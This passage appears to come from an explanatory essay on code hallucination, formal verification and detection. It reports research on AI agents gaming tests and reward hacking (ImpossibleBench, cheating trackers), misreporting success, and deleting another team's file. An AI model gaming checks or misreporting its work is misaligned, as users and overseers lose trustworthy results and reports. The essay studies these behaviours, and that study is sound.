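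When a program failed, sending the original request again produced as many correct answers as explaining the failure with error messages. With error messages, the model got 20 failed programs to run, and 14 of them were correct. Of the 21 wrong answers in that condition, 15 came from programs that had run the first time and so never entered the repair loop.

One weakness of the comparison is that most of the messages may have concerned a banned import rather than a false belief about the data. When the model had the description but only one attempt, 21 programs failed, 15 of them because they imported `sys`, a standard Python module that the experiment's safety rules did not allow. The failures in the repair condition may have been similar. With 90 answers per condition, the comparison also cannot rule out that the messages made a real difference of 12 or 13 percentage points in either direction.

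The dataset description contained facts that no error message would have supplied, such as which code stands for which age group. When the description was left out, 39 of the 71 programs that ran selected the wrong data, compared with 4 of 69 when it was included.

A capable agent can sometimes find such facts when asked to look. In *Blind to What They Can Fix* (2026), agents wrote programs that could include their own checks, and the researchers then changed the conditions the programs ran in. They called the agent back after every failure, whether or not a check had detected it, and told it nothing about the change. OpenAI's Codex repaired 69 of the 77 failures that no check had detected in the video game Seaquest, and all 92 in two other settings. It did as well with no information as with a report of what had happened. Two weaker models managed this in only one of the settings. For Codex,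 then, the main obstacle was that nothing had prompted it to look again.

Trying again doesn't help if the agent has no way to find the correct term. *SilentProbe* (2026) studied agents that query online services, including services that return an empty list instead of an error when a search term is invalid. Of 94 runs that ended with an empty list, the agent tried another term in 11 and never found one that worked. In one case it went from `information security` to `security` and then to `cybersecurity`, but the term the service accepted was `it`. In 12% of cases the agent gave the user a figure that had not come from the service. A list of accepted terms would have solved the problem, and an error message that included the list might have too.

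### How training can favour a substitution

Developers train coding models partly by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a program scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring kinds of attempt more likely. Tests are a convenient way to produce the scores, but they give a correct repair the same score as a substitution they fail to detect.

Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at the refund problem. It finds the `status` column in 10 of them. In 20 it substitutes something that the tests don't catch, in 40 the program still crashes, and in 30 the model stops and reports that the column is missing. Only passing attempts earn a reward. In a simplified form of training, each round doubles the weight of whatever passed. After five rounds the shares are:

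| Outcome | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Correct repair | 10% | 31% |
| Substitution that passes | 20% | 62% |
| Crash | 40% | 4% |
| Report of the missing column | 30% | 3% |

The pass rate has risen from 30% to 93%, and the model finds the right answer three times as often. Training has made both substitutions and correct repairs more common at the expense of honest reports, which earned nothing. It has not favoured substitution over correction, since there are still two substitutions for every correct repair. If the table held no information about refunds, no correct repair would be possible and almost all outcomes would be substitutions.

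A penalty for failing can change this. Let *m* again be the share of wrong programs that pass the tests, and let a failed attempt cost *k*. A model that can't find the fact then earns *m* − *k*(1 − *m*) on average by substituting and zero by reporting the problem. Reporting pays better when

*k* > *m* / (1 − *m*).

If the tests miss 30% of wrong programs, a penalty of 0.43 is enough. If they miss 90%, the penalty has to be above 9. A model trained with that penalty would do best by giving up on any task where its chance of passing was below 90%.

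Repairs that pass the tests but leave the fault in place are common enough to matter. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) confirmed 170 such silent failures in 1,030 runs by agents repairing code in security-focused tasks.

None of this proves that training caused GPT-5's behaviour in Twiss's experiment. Twiss, an outsider, guessed that developers had trained models on whether users accepted the suggested code, a related cause because it also rewards code that runs and looks right. According to CyberScoop, researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, likewise think that cheating comes from how developers train and align a model. They found no link between cheating and how capable the model is.

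### When the tests contradict the task

In Twiss's experiment, a person had to judge whether each answer was helpful. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) automated a similar measurement in *ImpossibleBench*. They altered the tests in existing programming benchmarks to contradict the written task descriptions. For example, a test might require a function to return 3 where the description implies 2. They told the models to follow the description and to stop if the tests were wrong. No solution that follows the description can pass, so the pass rate measures how often a model violated the description to satisfy the tests.

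GPT-5 passed 76% of the altered SWE-bench tasks in which one expected answer was wrong and 54% of those in which the tests contradicted each other. On short, self-contained problems with one wrong expected answer, it passed only 2.9%. More capable models generally had higher pass rates on the SWE-bench tasks, which doesn't fit the British finding, although newer Claude models had lower rates than an older one.

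The repair loop, which let models submit again after a failure, raised their average score on the ordinary SWE-bench tasks from 80% to 83%, but it also raised the rate of illegitimate passes on the contradictory tasks from 33% to 38%.

Instructions had a much larger effect. On the short problems with contradictory tests, GPT-5's rate was 92% under a loose prompt and 1% when the prompt told it to stop and explain any flaw in the tests. Letting models end the task and ask for a person cut GPT-5's rate on the contradictory SWE-bench tasks from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, but helped Claude Opus 4.1 much less. Many of these passes therefore happened because the models had no easy alternative, as with the models Twiss told to return only code.

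Developers can build a similar way out into a repair tool. *Trustworthy Runtime Error Healing in Real-World Repositories* (2026) prompts a model to repair a crashed program while the program is still running. The prompt also tells the model to raise the original error again if it can't find a safe repair, so that the programmer still has the error.

An exit carries the opposite risk, that an agent gives up on a problem it could have solved. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) tested this with a temporary fault in the agents' tools. The agent handed over the task in 10 of 816 runs. All ten were among 24 runs by two models in which the editing tool had failed first. In the other 14, the agent carried on and produced a patch. The risk looks small at that rate, though a temporary tool fault is easier to get past than a missing fact.

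The models in *ImpossibleBench* are now old, but newer models' behavior still depends on what appears to count as success. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports experiments with six frontier models and over 20,000 agents. When agents learned that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round. The rate was 94% among agents that had seen a teammate's cheat accepted.

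### Shortcuts and false beliefs

The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, compares 20 models by the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the rates ranged from 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Small differences between models mean little, since the uncertainty range for Claude Opus 5.5, at 4.1%, runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, but chance can't explain a gap of 62 points. The developers of the models that cheat least presumably also train them to pass checks, so frequent cheating can't be an unavoidable result of such training.

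The cheating rate doesn't measure how many false beliefs a model has. A model that mistakes cents for euros isn't cheating, so it could make that mistake in every program and still score 0%. An agent that knows all the relevant facts can still take a shortcut, which raises its rate.

Individual cases can be hard to classify. In one of Gray Swan's scenarios, according to Faisal, an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report. The agent may have known that the file was in use, or it may have assumed that it wasn't. The damage is the same either way, but the remedies differ, because better information would prevent only a mistaken deletion.

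A model's written reasoning sometimes shows whether it knew its report was false. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, looked at 8,600 real coding sessions and found severe misreporting of success in about 2%. In one of them, an agent that had to update a set of tests told the user it had converted them, although its reasoning shows it knew it had removed a failing one.

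Asking the model afterwards whether it cheated is less reliable. According to CyberScoop, the UK AI Security Institute found that models failed to acknowledge their own cheating. A denial could be a sincere mistake as easily as concealment.

A better test is to supply the missing fact and see whether the code changes. If the model uses the `status` column to leave out refunds once it has been told about it, it probably lacked that fact before. If it still subtracts the shipping costs, ignorance no longer explains the error well. Necula did something similar by adding descriptions of the datasets. Among programs that ran, the share that selected the wrong data fell from over half to about one in seventeen, so most of those errors evidently came from not knowing the codes.

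## Proof assistants and the full specification

An ordinary type checker treats cents and euros alike as numbers, but in some languages types can express much more. Lean is both a programming language and a proof assistant, meaning software that checks mathematical proofs. A Lean type can contain a program's full specification, which is everything the program's result must satisfy. Lean then rejects the program unless it comes with a valid proof that the result meets the specification.

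### How a theorem can be a type

Lean treats a mathematical statement as a type and a proof of the statement as a program of that type. Logicians call this idea *propositions as types*. Here is a small theorem with its proof:

```lean
theorem sum_swap (a b : Nat) : a + b = b + a :=
  Nat.add_comm a b
```

The statement `a + b = b + a` is the type, and the second line is the program. `Nat.add_comm`, a theorem in Lean's library, works like a function that takes two natural numbers and returns a proof that their sum is the same in either order. Lean works out the type of the second line, checks that it matches the statement and accepts the proof.

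A model might instead write `Nat.plus_comm`, a plausible guess because Rocq, another proof assistant, long had a theorem called `plus_comm`. Lean's library has no such theorem, so the proof fails. `Nat.mul_comm a b` uses a real theorem, but it proves `a * b = b * a`, so it fails too.

The second failure is more remarkable because an ordinary type checker would miss a comparable mistake, such as using NumPy's `std` for the sample standard deviation. A Lean theorem's type is exactly the statement it proves, so if a model misremembers that statement, a proof that uses the theorem will almost always fail to type-check.

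An author can get a statement past Lean's check without proving it, either by writing `sorry` in place of the proof, which produces a warning, or by declaring the statement an axiom. Readers can ask Lean to list both. The checker itself may also be faulty. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post on how to interpret such proofs, mentions a soundness bug in Lean, the kind of bug that could let a false theorem through. Comparator, a tool released in June 2026 according to Lean's project timeline, exports proofs and checks them again independently.

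### An ordered list with nothing in it

The function below is supposed to sort a list of numbers. Its return type requires a list `ys` and a proof that no number in `ys` is larger than a later one.

```lean
def sort (xs : List Nat) :
    { ys : List Nat // ys.Pairwise (· ≤ ·) } :=
  ⟨[], List.Pairwise.nil⟩
```

The function always returns an empty list. Lean accepts it because an empty list contains no numbers in the wrong order, and `List.Pairwise.nil` is the library's proof of that. Lean gives only a routine warning that the function never uses `xs`.

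The specification is incomplete, since it says nothing about how the output relates to the input. Some obvious additions are still too weak. For the input 3, 1, 3, the right answer is 1, 3, 3:

| Added condition | Wrong output it still allows |
|---|---|
| None | An empty list |
| The output is as long as the input | 0, 0, 0 |
| The two lists contain the same values | 1, 3 |
| The output is a rearrangement of the input | None |

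The last condition works because it counts repeated values. In Lean, it changes the return type to this:

```lean
{ ys : List Nat // ys.Pairwise (· ≤ ·) ∧ ys.Perm xs }
```

The empty list no longer passes, since nobody can prove that it is a rearrangement of 3, 1, 3. For numbers, the two conditions leave exactly one possible output for each input, so any function that Lean accepts with this type sorts correctly. It may still be very slow, because the type doesn't limit its running time. A function with a complete proof will also put the shop's largest orders last, even if the shop wanted them first.

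### Programs with machine-checked proofs

Dafny and Verus automate more of the proof. A programmer states what must be true before and after a function runs, and a solver tries to prove that the code meets those conditions, often with hints about the loops. Dafny is its own language, while Verus checks Rust programs.

*A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) tested whether off-the-shelf language models could write programs that provably met thousands of formal specifications. The models succeeded on 82% of the specifications in Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean. The three sets contained different problems, so these rates don't show which language is easiest. Language models had also translated many of the specifications from other benchmarks, so a program could meet a mistranslated specification and still not solve the original problem.

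*VERINA*, another 2025 benchmark, by Ye, Yan and colleagues, tests specification writing separately, using 189 programming tasks in Lean. The best model got about half of the specifications right, but in a single attempt it found proofs for fewer than one task in twenty. The researchers judged specifications largely by testing whether they accepted the right output for an input and rejected wrong ones. The first version of `sort` would fail such a test if the wrong outputs included an empty list. Somebody still has to know the right answer and think of a revealing wrong one, so the oracle problem applies to specifications too.

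The success rates for proofs are badly out of date. Anthropic has since used AI to write a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is greater than 2. The Xena post's author, whom Anthropic asked to look at the proof, ran out of memory trying to compile its 13 million lines and needed a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. A model that can write proofs this long should have little trouble with a sorting function. But a better prover can also more easily prove that a wrong program meets a weak specification.

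### Specifications that run but say the wrong thing

Many systems have a language model translate a problem into a formal language and a conventional program solve it. The solver's answer is then reliable for the problem as translated. In *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis*, Vaccarino, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) measured how often the translation was wrong and whether anything revealed the error. They used logic problems, in which a solver decides whether a conclusion follows from some premises; constraint problems, in which it finds values that satisfy a list of conditions; and planning problems, which describe a starting position and a goal.

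A small mistranslation can change the answer. Suppose each employee works either mornings or evenings, but not both, and Ana works mornings. It follows that Ana doesn't work evenings. If the model writes an ordinary logical "or", which allows both, the solver raises no error and reports that the question is undecided, which is correct for the premises it was given.

The table shows results for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 with one attempt at each translation. The last column is calculated from the published counts.

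| | Translations | Wrong | Wrong but ran | Share of wrong ones that ran | Share of running ones that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | 5,020 | 1,088 | 957 | 88.0% | 20% |
| Constraints | 346 | 220 | 86 | 39.1% | 41% |
| Planning | 600 | 187 | 187 | 100% | 31% |

Two in five of the translations of constraint problems that ran were faulty, because the models got so many of these problems wrong. Constraint problems look safest in the fifth column because errors exposed most of the wrong translations, but the last column is more relevant to someone who has just received an answer from the solver.

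For logic and constraints, Vaccarino and colleagues checked only the final answer. A wrong translation can give the right answer by luck, so the true share of faulty translations is probably higher.

The planning figures need a correction in the other direction, because 116 of the 187 failures came from faulty problem descriptions in the benchmark. A template had filled in a robot's name where its position should have been, producing sentences such as "The robot is at tile robot1", and had reversed the directions between tiles. Both models translated this text faithfully and were marked wrong on all 58 affected problems in the sample. After the researchers repaired the text, Haiku solved 52 of the 58 and Sonnet 49. Without the 116 cases, about 15% of the planning translations were wrong, and all of those still ran.

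Feeding solver errors back to the model raised accuracy on the constraint problems by 10.7 percentage points but made no difference for logic or planning, where few or none of the wrong translations caused a solver error. Comparing several translations of the same problem wouldn't have helped much either. On the harder set of logic problems, Sonnet got about 23% of 500 answers wrong, but three separate translations disagreed on only 7 problems.

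Asking a model to review its own translation often did harm. Across all the experiments, which also included two open-weight models, self-review broke 11.8% of the correct translations, and it broke more than it fixed. On the logic problems, Haiku and Sonnet flagged errors in 90.6% of their correct translations.

Vaccarino and colleagues replaced this self-review with fixed checks that need no language model. For example, their tool DRAGO tests whether the premises contradict each other and whether a planning file has as many objects as the text mentions. The model then attempts a repair, which DRAGO keeps only if the checks find less wrong than before and the repair passes further safeguards. This process broke 1.3% of the correct translations and raised accuracy by an average of 12.9 points compared with a single attempt.

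The main error DRAGO cannot catch is a missing condition. Suppose a school wants a timetable in which no teacher has two classes at once, and the model leaves that condition out. The solver will still return a timetable, and nothing in the formal version will reveal the omission. The sorting function that returned an empty list also passed because its specification left out a condition.

### Statements that are hard to read

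A mistaken specification can also come from a false belief about the formal language, which is a form of fabricated semantics. The Xena post gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that says *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* never equals *cⁿ* for natural numbers when *n* is at least 3. It looks right, but it is false in Lean, where 0 is a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

Lean compiles this statement but won't accept a proof of it, because it is false. A mistake that makes a statement too easy to prove is more dangerous. Suppose a theorem about a shop's stock assumes that some count is below zero, but the author has declared counts as natural numbers. No count can meet the assumption, so Lean will accept a proof of the theorem whatever its conclusion.

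An expert can spot the zero in Fermat's theorem at a glance, but other statements depend on long chains of definitions. The Xena post describes a Lean version of the Hodge conjecture, a problem in geometry, whose statement alone needs over 10,000 lines of code beyond Lean's main mathematics library. The company Axiom announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups. That theorem's statement relies on definitions in about 5,600 lines of AI-written code, and the post's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the important ones.

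According to the post, the best evidence that Axiom stated the theorem correctly is that its system could prove it. This is good evidence against some mistakes. If a definition described the wrong group, the real group would be missing from the list, and the theorem would most likely be false. But if a definition was loose enough to cover extra groups, the theorem would be easier to prove, and proving it would not reveal the mistake.

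The formal theorem may also differ from the theorem in the paper. OpenAI published 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, many with Lean code. The Xena post counts 290 theorems that come with code, and for about 38 of them the code doesn't state the paper's main result. One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra that had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean file is only Corollary 5.4. OpenAI never said that the code covered the main results, but a reader who sees "checked in Lean" beside a paper could easily assume that it does. The check is still useful where it applies. OpenAI's collection has had three retractions, all because of a sign error, and none of those papers had been put into Lean.

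Google DeepMind's *Formal Papers* is a collection of research papers that AI has translated into Lean. According to its notice, Lean has checked the proofs, which don't use `sorry`, but people still need to verify whether the formal statements match the papers.

### What the Yang–Mills committee had to judge

In October 2026, OpenAI produced a computer-checked proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory exists in four dimensions. The theory describes the particles that carry the strong nuclear force, and "exists" means it has a rigorous mathematical definition. This is half of a Millennium Prize problem. *Quantum Yang–Mills Theory*, Jaffe and Witten's description of the problem, also requires a proof that the theory has a mass gap, meaning a minimum energy for any state other than empty space.

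Five outside experts, chaired by the physicist David Gross and including Arthur Jaffe, then examined the result. On 3 November, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that they were checking whether the definitions and problem statements in the Lean code matched the standard ones in physics and mathematics, and whether the formal version agreed with the informal account.

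In their statement of 25 November, Douglas and colleagues wrote that a computer determines whether the proof is valid, and that the hard question is "whether the theorem proved is the one announced". They found the formal theorem that OpenAI first offered "a bit too weak" to establish that the theory it had constructed was Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, and the submission passed them.

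An existence theorem can be too weak if it lists too few properties, because something simpler than the intended object may have them all. The standard axioms for a quantum field theory, for example, also hold for particles that never interact, so proving that some theory satisfies them would not be enough. OpenAI's construction turned out to be the right one, but the statement proved about it was too weak. Similarly, a correct sorting function may have a type that guarantees only an ordered list. Its user can't learn from the type that the function keeps all the numbers, but somebody can later add that condition to the specification and prove it.

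Writing that condition required specialists who knew what physicists mean by Yang–Mills theory. They also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work the construction builds on, which proof checkers do not test for. The committee drew criticism for holding back the material while checking it. On 25 November it released everything else it had received from OpenAI, marking each item as unassessed and listing the problems it knew about.

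## What code's partial verifiability implies for hallucination research

Code is partially verifiable, meaning a machine can detect some false outputs but not others. This is true to a lesser degree in other fields, such as law, where a program can look up whether a court case exists, but someone has to read the judgment to find out whether a lawyer has described it correctly. A machine can check an unusually large part of code, and doing so takes few resources, so researchers can study hallucination there on a scale that would be impractical elsewhere. How much they learn about hallucination in general depends on how the falsehoods a machine can detect differ from those it can't.

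### What a detector learns from test results

Researchers need many examples marked as true or false to measure hallucinations or train a detector. Code appeals to them mainly because a test suite can quickly mark thousands of programs, whereas an expert has to read each piece of medical advice. Researchers who rely on these marks assume that a failed check is a good substitute for a judgement that the code rests on a falsehood.

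*CodeTD* describes a detector built from such labels. It predicts whether a program is correct without running it. To do this, it uses attention, the weights that determine how much a language model draws on each earlier token when it processes a new one.

1. A language model reads the task description followed by the generated code.
2. The detector turns the attention weights into a graph in which two tokens are close together if one draws heavily on the other.
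3. It measures how tightly the code's tokens connect to the description's tokens, on the theory that a model hallucinates when its attention drifts away from the task.
4. A classifier, trained on programs with known test results, turns these measurements into a probability that the program is right.

The usual score for a detector is the chance that it ranks a random right program above a random wrong one, so guessing scores 50%. *CodeTD* reports scores of 86% on HumanEval, 81% on MBPP and 69% on BigCodeBench for programs written by DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B. The linter Pylint scored 55%, 53% and 61%. Linters did badly because about 78% of the wrong programs had logical errors, meaning they didn't do what the task asked.

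Counting error messages, as Miranda-Pena and colleagues did, would miss most of those 78%. Test results include them but don't distinguish fabricated semantics from ordinary mistakes.

The detector may score well partly by recognising difficult tasks, since solutions were right less often when they or the task descriptions were longer. Comparing solutions to the same task removes that advantage. When the detector chose the best of 25 solutions by DeepSeek-Coder to each HumanEval problem, the share of right answers rose from 39% to 57%, so it does pick up something about the individual program. With Magicoder, a stronger model, the share rose only from 72.5% to 74.3%, a gain well within the uncertainty.

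The detector may also learn patterns specific to one benchmark. When the researchers trained it on MBPP and tested it on HumanEval, its score fell from 86% to 72% for DeepSeek-Coder and from 79% to 57% for Magicoder. They suspect that differences between the two sets of prompts contributed to the drop.

Gaps in the tests are harder to notice. Suppose 300 of 1,000 programs are wrong and the tests expose 240 of them. The other 60 enter the training data labelled as correct. If many of them treat cents as euros, the detector learns to accept that error. Because the evaluation uses the same tests, a detector that flagged all 60 would score lower than one that missed them. To find such errors, researchers would need to check a sample of the passing programs another way, such as by having experts read them.

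The labels might still be good enough if all falsehoods look alike inside a model. A detector trained on errors that tests catch would then also find errors that tests miss, and perhaps false statements in prose. *CodeTD* contains some evidence that falsehoods don't all look alike. A version of the classifier could often predict from the attention patterns which kind of error a program would produce. For CodeLlama 7B, it identified 98% of the programs that read past the end of a list and 76% of those that used an undefined name. Different errors evidently produce different patterns, though the patterns may also have something in common. One could test this directly by training the detector only on programs that crash and checking whether it finds programs that run but give wrong answers.

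### Fewer errors, all of them hidden

Suppose a model writes 1,000 programs, of which 150 have a visible error and 50 have a hidden one. An agent then fixes 135 of the visible errors but turns the other 15 into hidden ones.

| | Before repair | After repair |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 800 | 935 |
| Wrong, and the error shows | 150 | 0 |
| Wrong, and the error is hidden | 50 | 65 |
| Error rate | 20% | 6.5% |
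| Hidden errors as a share of all errors | 25% | 100% |

The repairs have cut the error rate by two thirds, and every remaining error is in a program that runs cleanly. A clean run is also now slightly weaker evidence that a program is correct. Before the repairs, 850 programs ran cleanly and 50 of them (5.9%) were wrong. Now all 1,000 run cleanly and 6.5% are wrong. Repairs avoid weakening this evidence only if fewer than about 6% of them hide the error instead of fixing it.

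The repairs may change a user's trust much more than they change the programs. A user who judges the model by its visible errors would put its error rate at 15% before the repairs and at zero afterwards. Suppose that before the repairs, this user fixed the visible errors correctly and read every program closely enough to find 60% of the hidden ones, so 20 wrong programs got through. If the user now reads only one program in five with the same care, about 57 get through. That is nearly three times as many wrong programs, even though the model's output is three times as reliable as before.

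This result depends on the user reading less. If the user read as much as before, 26 wrong programs would get through instead of 20, but the user would no longer have to fix 150 errors by hand, which many people would consider worthwhile. The one-tenth figure is also an assumption. If the rate were 81%, the worst among o3-mini's repairs of GPT-4's programs, the example would end with about 170 hidden errors.

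Pang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *More Powerful, Less Verifiable?*, found a similar pattern in models that answer questions about images. Five volunteers judged each statement about an image within 20 seconds. A false statement counted as obvious if at least four volunteers judged it correctly, and as elusive if at most two did, or if three did but the group was slow. For example, calling a cloudy sky clear is an obvious error, while calling a boat wooden can be an elusive one.

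The researchers then trained three models with reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct answers. For LLaVA-OneVision 8B, the error rate fell from 47% to 19% on questions about obvious falsehoods and from 67% to 43% on questions about elusive ones. Training removed 58% of the obvious errors but only 36% of the elusive ones.

In a further experiment, ten people judged 100 faulty sentences from this model's image descriptions before training and 100 from after it, without knowing which were which. They noticed 70% of the errors from before training and 60% of those from after. On a separate set of images, the share of captions with an invented object fell from 29.6% to 28.8%. If both results applied to the same captions, the share with an unnoticed error would rise from about 9% to 12%. With one model and 100 sentences per version, chance may explain part of the difference.

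Pang and colleagues reversed the effect by penalising wrong answers more heavily on questions people had found hard to check. Accuracy on elusive falsehoods rose from 57% to 65%, and people noticed 77% of the errors that remained. Developers of coding models could weight mistakes in the same way, but someone would first have to find enough hidden mistakes to train on.

In code, too, the errors of stronger models seem harder to notice. When Miranda-Pena and colleagues asked o3-mini to judge programs written for BigCodeBench, it flagged 43% of Gemma2 2B's faulty programs and 48% of Granite 3B's, but only 11% to 16% of those by the four stronger models. The pattern is less clear on the other two benchmarks. Vague instructions and flawed tests may explain some of the gap on BigCodeBench, because a judge has little to notice in a program that failed for those reasons.

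### A paper that exists and a paper that supports the claim

Scholarly references are the closest match in prose to imported packages, because a reader can also check them at several levels.

| Question about code | Question about a reference |
|---|---|
| Does the package exist? | Does the paper exist? |
| Does the function take this argument? | Are the authors, title and year right? |
| Does the function do what the code assumes? | Does the paper support the claim? |

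In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked three chatbots for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation. Each gave a different title that was plausible but wrong. Two also named the wrong university. Searching a library catalogue for any of these titles would find nothing, just as Python finds no `ordertools`.

The third question in the table takes more work to answer. Kevin Wu, Eric Wu and colleagues (2025), in *An automated framework for assessing how well LLMs cite relevant medical references*, had models answer medical questions with sources, then checked whether the links worked and whether the cited pages supported the statements. Models without web access often gave links that did not work. Web search largely removes that problem because it returns pages that exist. But even for GPT-4o with web search, the cited sources did not support about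 30% of individual statements, and nearly half of the responses contained at least one such statement. The result resembles that for the repaired programs, since search removes the falsehoods a machine can easily catch and leaves many of the others.

A reference is harder to check than a package, because somebody has to decide to look the reference up and the result is less conclusive. PyPI lists every package that pip installs from it by default, but no catalogue lists every paper, and a real dissertation from 1962 may be missing from all the catalogues. A checker that rejected every reference it couldn't find would reject many real ones.

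A claim with an invented reference may still be true, so removing the reference can leave a true sentence without support. An invented function can't perform the step it was called for, so removing the call usually leaves that step missing from the program.

References are easier to check than code in one respect. A paper is a fixed text written for people, and a reader can often settle whether it supports a claim by finding the right paragraph. A function's behaviour may depend on the version, the settings and the data, and its documentation may not mention the case that matters. But prose can't be run like a function, so a person or a model always has to read the paper and judge whether it supports the claim.

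### Generating a name and judging it

Kalai and colleagues offer a theory of why models invent things at all, based on the relation between generating a statement and judging one. Take all plausible answers to a question and divide them into a set *V* of valid ones and a set *E* of errors. A judge sees an answer that is equally likely to be a valid one or a random error, and has to decide which it is. Any language model can act as this judge, by calling an answer valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|*E*|, where |*E*| is the number of possible errors. The researchers prove that

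generation error ≥ 2 × judging error − |*V*|/|*E*| − *δ*.

The term *δ* measures a mismatch between the model's probabilities and the frequencies in its training data. It is usually small after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text.

Suppose a function has one argument, which sets a time limit, and 100 names for it are equally plausible. The training data never mention the function, so the model gives each name a probability of 1% and generates a wrong name 99% of the time. When the same model is used to judge whether a name is valid, it labels every name invalid, because 1% is just below the threshold of 1/99. That label is wrong whenever the model is given the real name, which is half the time. Doubling this 50% error rate and subtracting 1/99 gives a lower bound of about 99% on how often the model generates a wrong name, which matches the actual rate.

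For facts that follow no pattern, the theory predicts that a pretrained model's hallucination rate will be at least the share of those facts that appear exactly once in its training data. If a fifth of birthdays in the data appear only once, the model should get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong. The theory fits Willison's advice to use well-known libraries. But unlike birthdays, argument names follow conventions, so a model can often guess them.

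A compiler's verdict doesn't depend on what the model has learned, so even the model in the example, which can only guess, could try names until one compiled. If five of the 100 names exist but only one sets the time limit, a single guess is an invented name 95% of the time, a real but wrong one 4% of the time and the right one 1% of the time. If the model keeps guessing until the compiler accepts a name, it never ends with an invented one. Its chance of ending with the right name rises from 1% to 20%, but its chance of ending with a real but wrong one rises from 4% to 80%. A capable model would read the documentation instead, but it would also have to guess if the documentation didn't show which name was right.

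The inequality applies to pretrained models, and Kalai and colleagues stress that hallucination is not inevitable after further training, since a system could answer from a database and otherwise say "I don't know". They argue that hallucinations persist largely because of how models are graded. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, including SWE-bench, give no credit for admitting uncertainty, so a model that guesses never scores worse on them than one that abstains.

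*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost all of them and got over three quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini abstained often and made far fewer errors, but its accuracy was slightly lower.

They propose stating a penalty for wrong answers in the question itself. If a model should answer only when its chance of being right is above *t*, the penalty should be *t*/(1 − *t*) points, which is 9 points for *t* = 90%. On SWE-bench, the tests determine what counts as wrong, so a penalty would discourage careless patches only as far as the tests can detect them, as in the refund example.

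### Learning from rejected examples

A hallucination detector also needs to learn what is false. In *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025) asked whether any algorithm could learn this from true statements alone, given unlimited time. They imagine a list of possible worlds, each with its own set of true statements. The detector doesn't know which world is real, but it sees the real world's true statements one after another and can find out which statements a language model would produce. It succeeds if it eventually settles on the right answer about whether the model ever produces a false statement.

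Suppose a function has a `retries` option and a hallucination detector sees only calls that worked. The option may accept any positive whole number, or it may have a maximum of 5, 6 or any other number. The language model writes calls with every positive whole number, so it hallucinates exactly when the option has a maximum.

If the detector receives only repeated calls with the values 1 to 5, it must eventually report that the model hallucinates, since the maximum may really be 5. Then a call with 6 appears. After enough calls with 1 to 6, the detector must report hallucination again, and then a call with 7 appears. If this goes on forever, every number works and the model never hallucinates, yet the detector keeps returning to the wrong verdict.

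One rejected call would help a great deal. If the detector learns that a call with 6 fails, it knows that the model hallucinates. Karbasi and colleagues prove that detection from true statements alone is impossible for most lists of worlds, but always possible if the detector also sees false statements labelled as false. It only has to wait for one that the model would produce. (Their own illustration of the impossible case, in which each world consists of the multiples of some number, doesn't work, because the smallest number the detector sees eventually reveals the world. The theorem doesn't depend on it.)

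Compilers and test suites produce such labelled errors in enormous numbers, an advantage of code over most prose. But the theorem assumes that every false statement eventually appears with the correct label. A program that reads a file's amounts as euros compiles whether the file stores euros or cents. A detector therefore can't distinguish the two cases using compiler labels, however many it collects. It would have to learn the unit from another source, such as documentation. Karbasi and colleagues leave open whether detection remains possible when some of the labelled errors are wrong.

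The theory sets a very strict standard because it concerns whether a model ever hallucinates. A programmer usually wants to know whether one particular answer is false, and a detector that was right 90% of the time would be useful. The theory also gives no estimate of how many labelled errors a detector needs, but it does support collecting errors as well as correct examples.

### Whether training on checkable tasks carries over

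Training on tasks that a program can grade, such as coding and mathematics, could make a model more truthful generally by teaching it to check its work. The same training could also teach the model to answer confidently whenever the grader can't distinguish correct answers from wrong ones.

Li and Ng (2025), in *The Hallucination Dilemma*, found more hallucination after such training. They compared six pairs of models, each an ordinary model and a related one trained for long step-by-step reasoning, such as DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1. The reasoning models gave or accepted false answers much more often on three sets of factual questions. But all twelve models are now old, and only two of the six reasoning models went through large-scale reinforcement learning. The other four learned by imitating R1's written reasoning, which may have its own effects.

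Li and Ng trace the problem to rewards that depend only on the final answer. A model that always gives the same wrong answer to a question receives zero reward every time, so training has no signal to move it towards a better answer. This explains how a confident error can survive training, but not why errors should become more common on questions that weren't used in training.

They solve this by scoring each sentence of the reasoning as well. A language model compares each sentence with a reference text and scores it 1 if the text supports it, −1 if the text contradicts it and 0 otherwise. This reduced hallucinations and improved accuracy on mathematics. *FaithRL* (Gui, Li and colleagues, 2026) likewise penalises unsupported steps, and reports fewer hallucinations with no loss of correct answers. *KnowRL* (2025) adds factual scores to the reward for a similar purpose. These methods make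 more of the task checkable, but they offer little help with questions that have no reference text.

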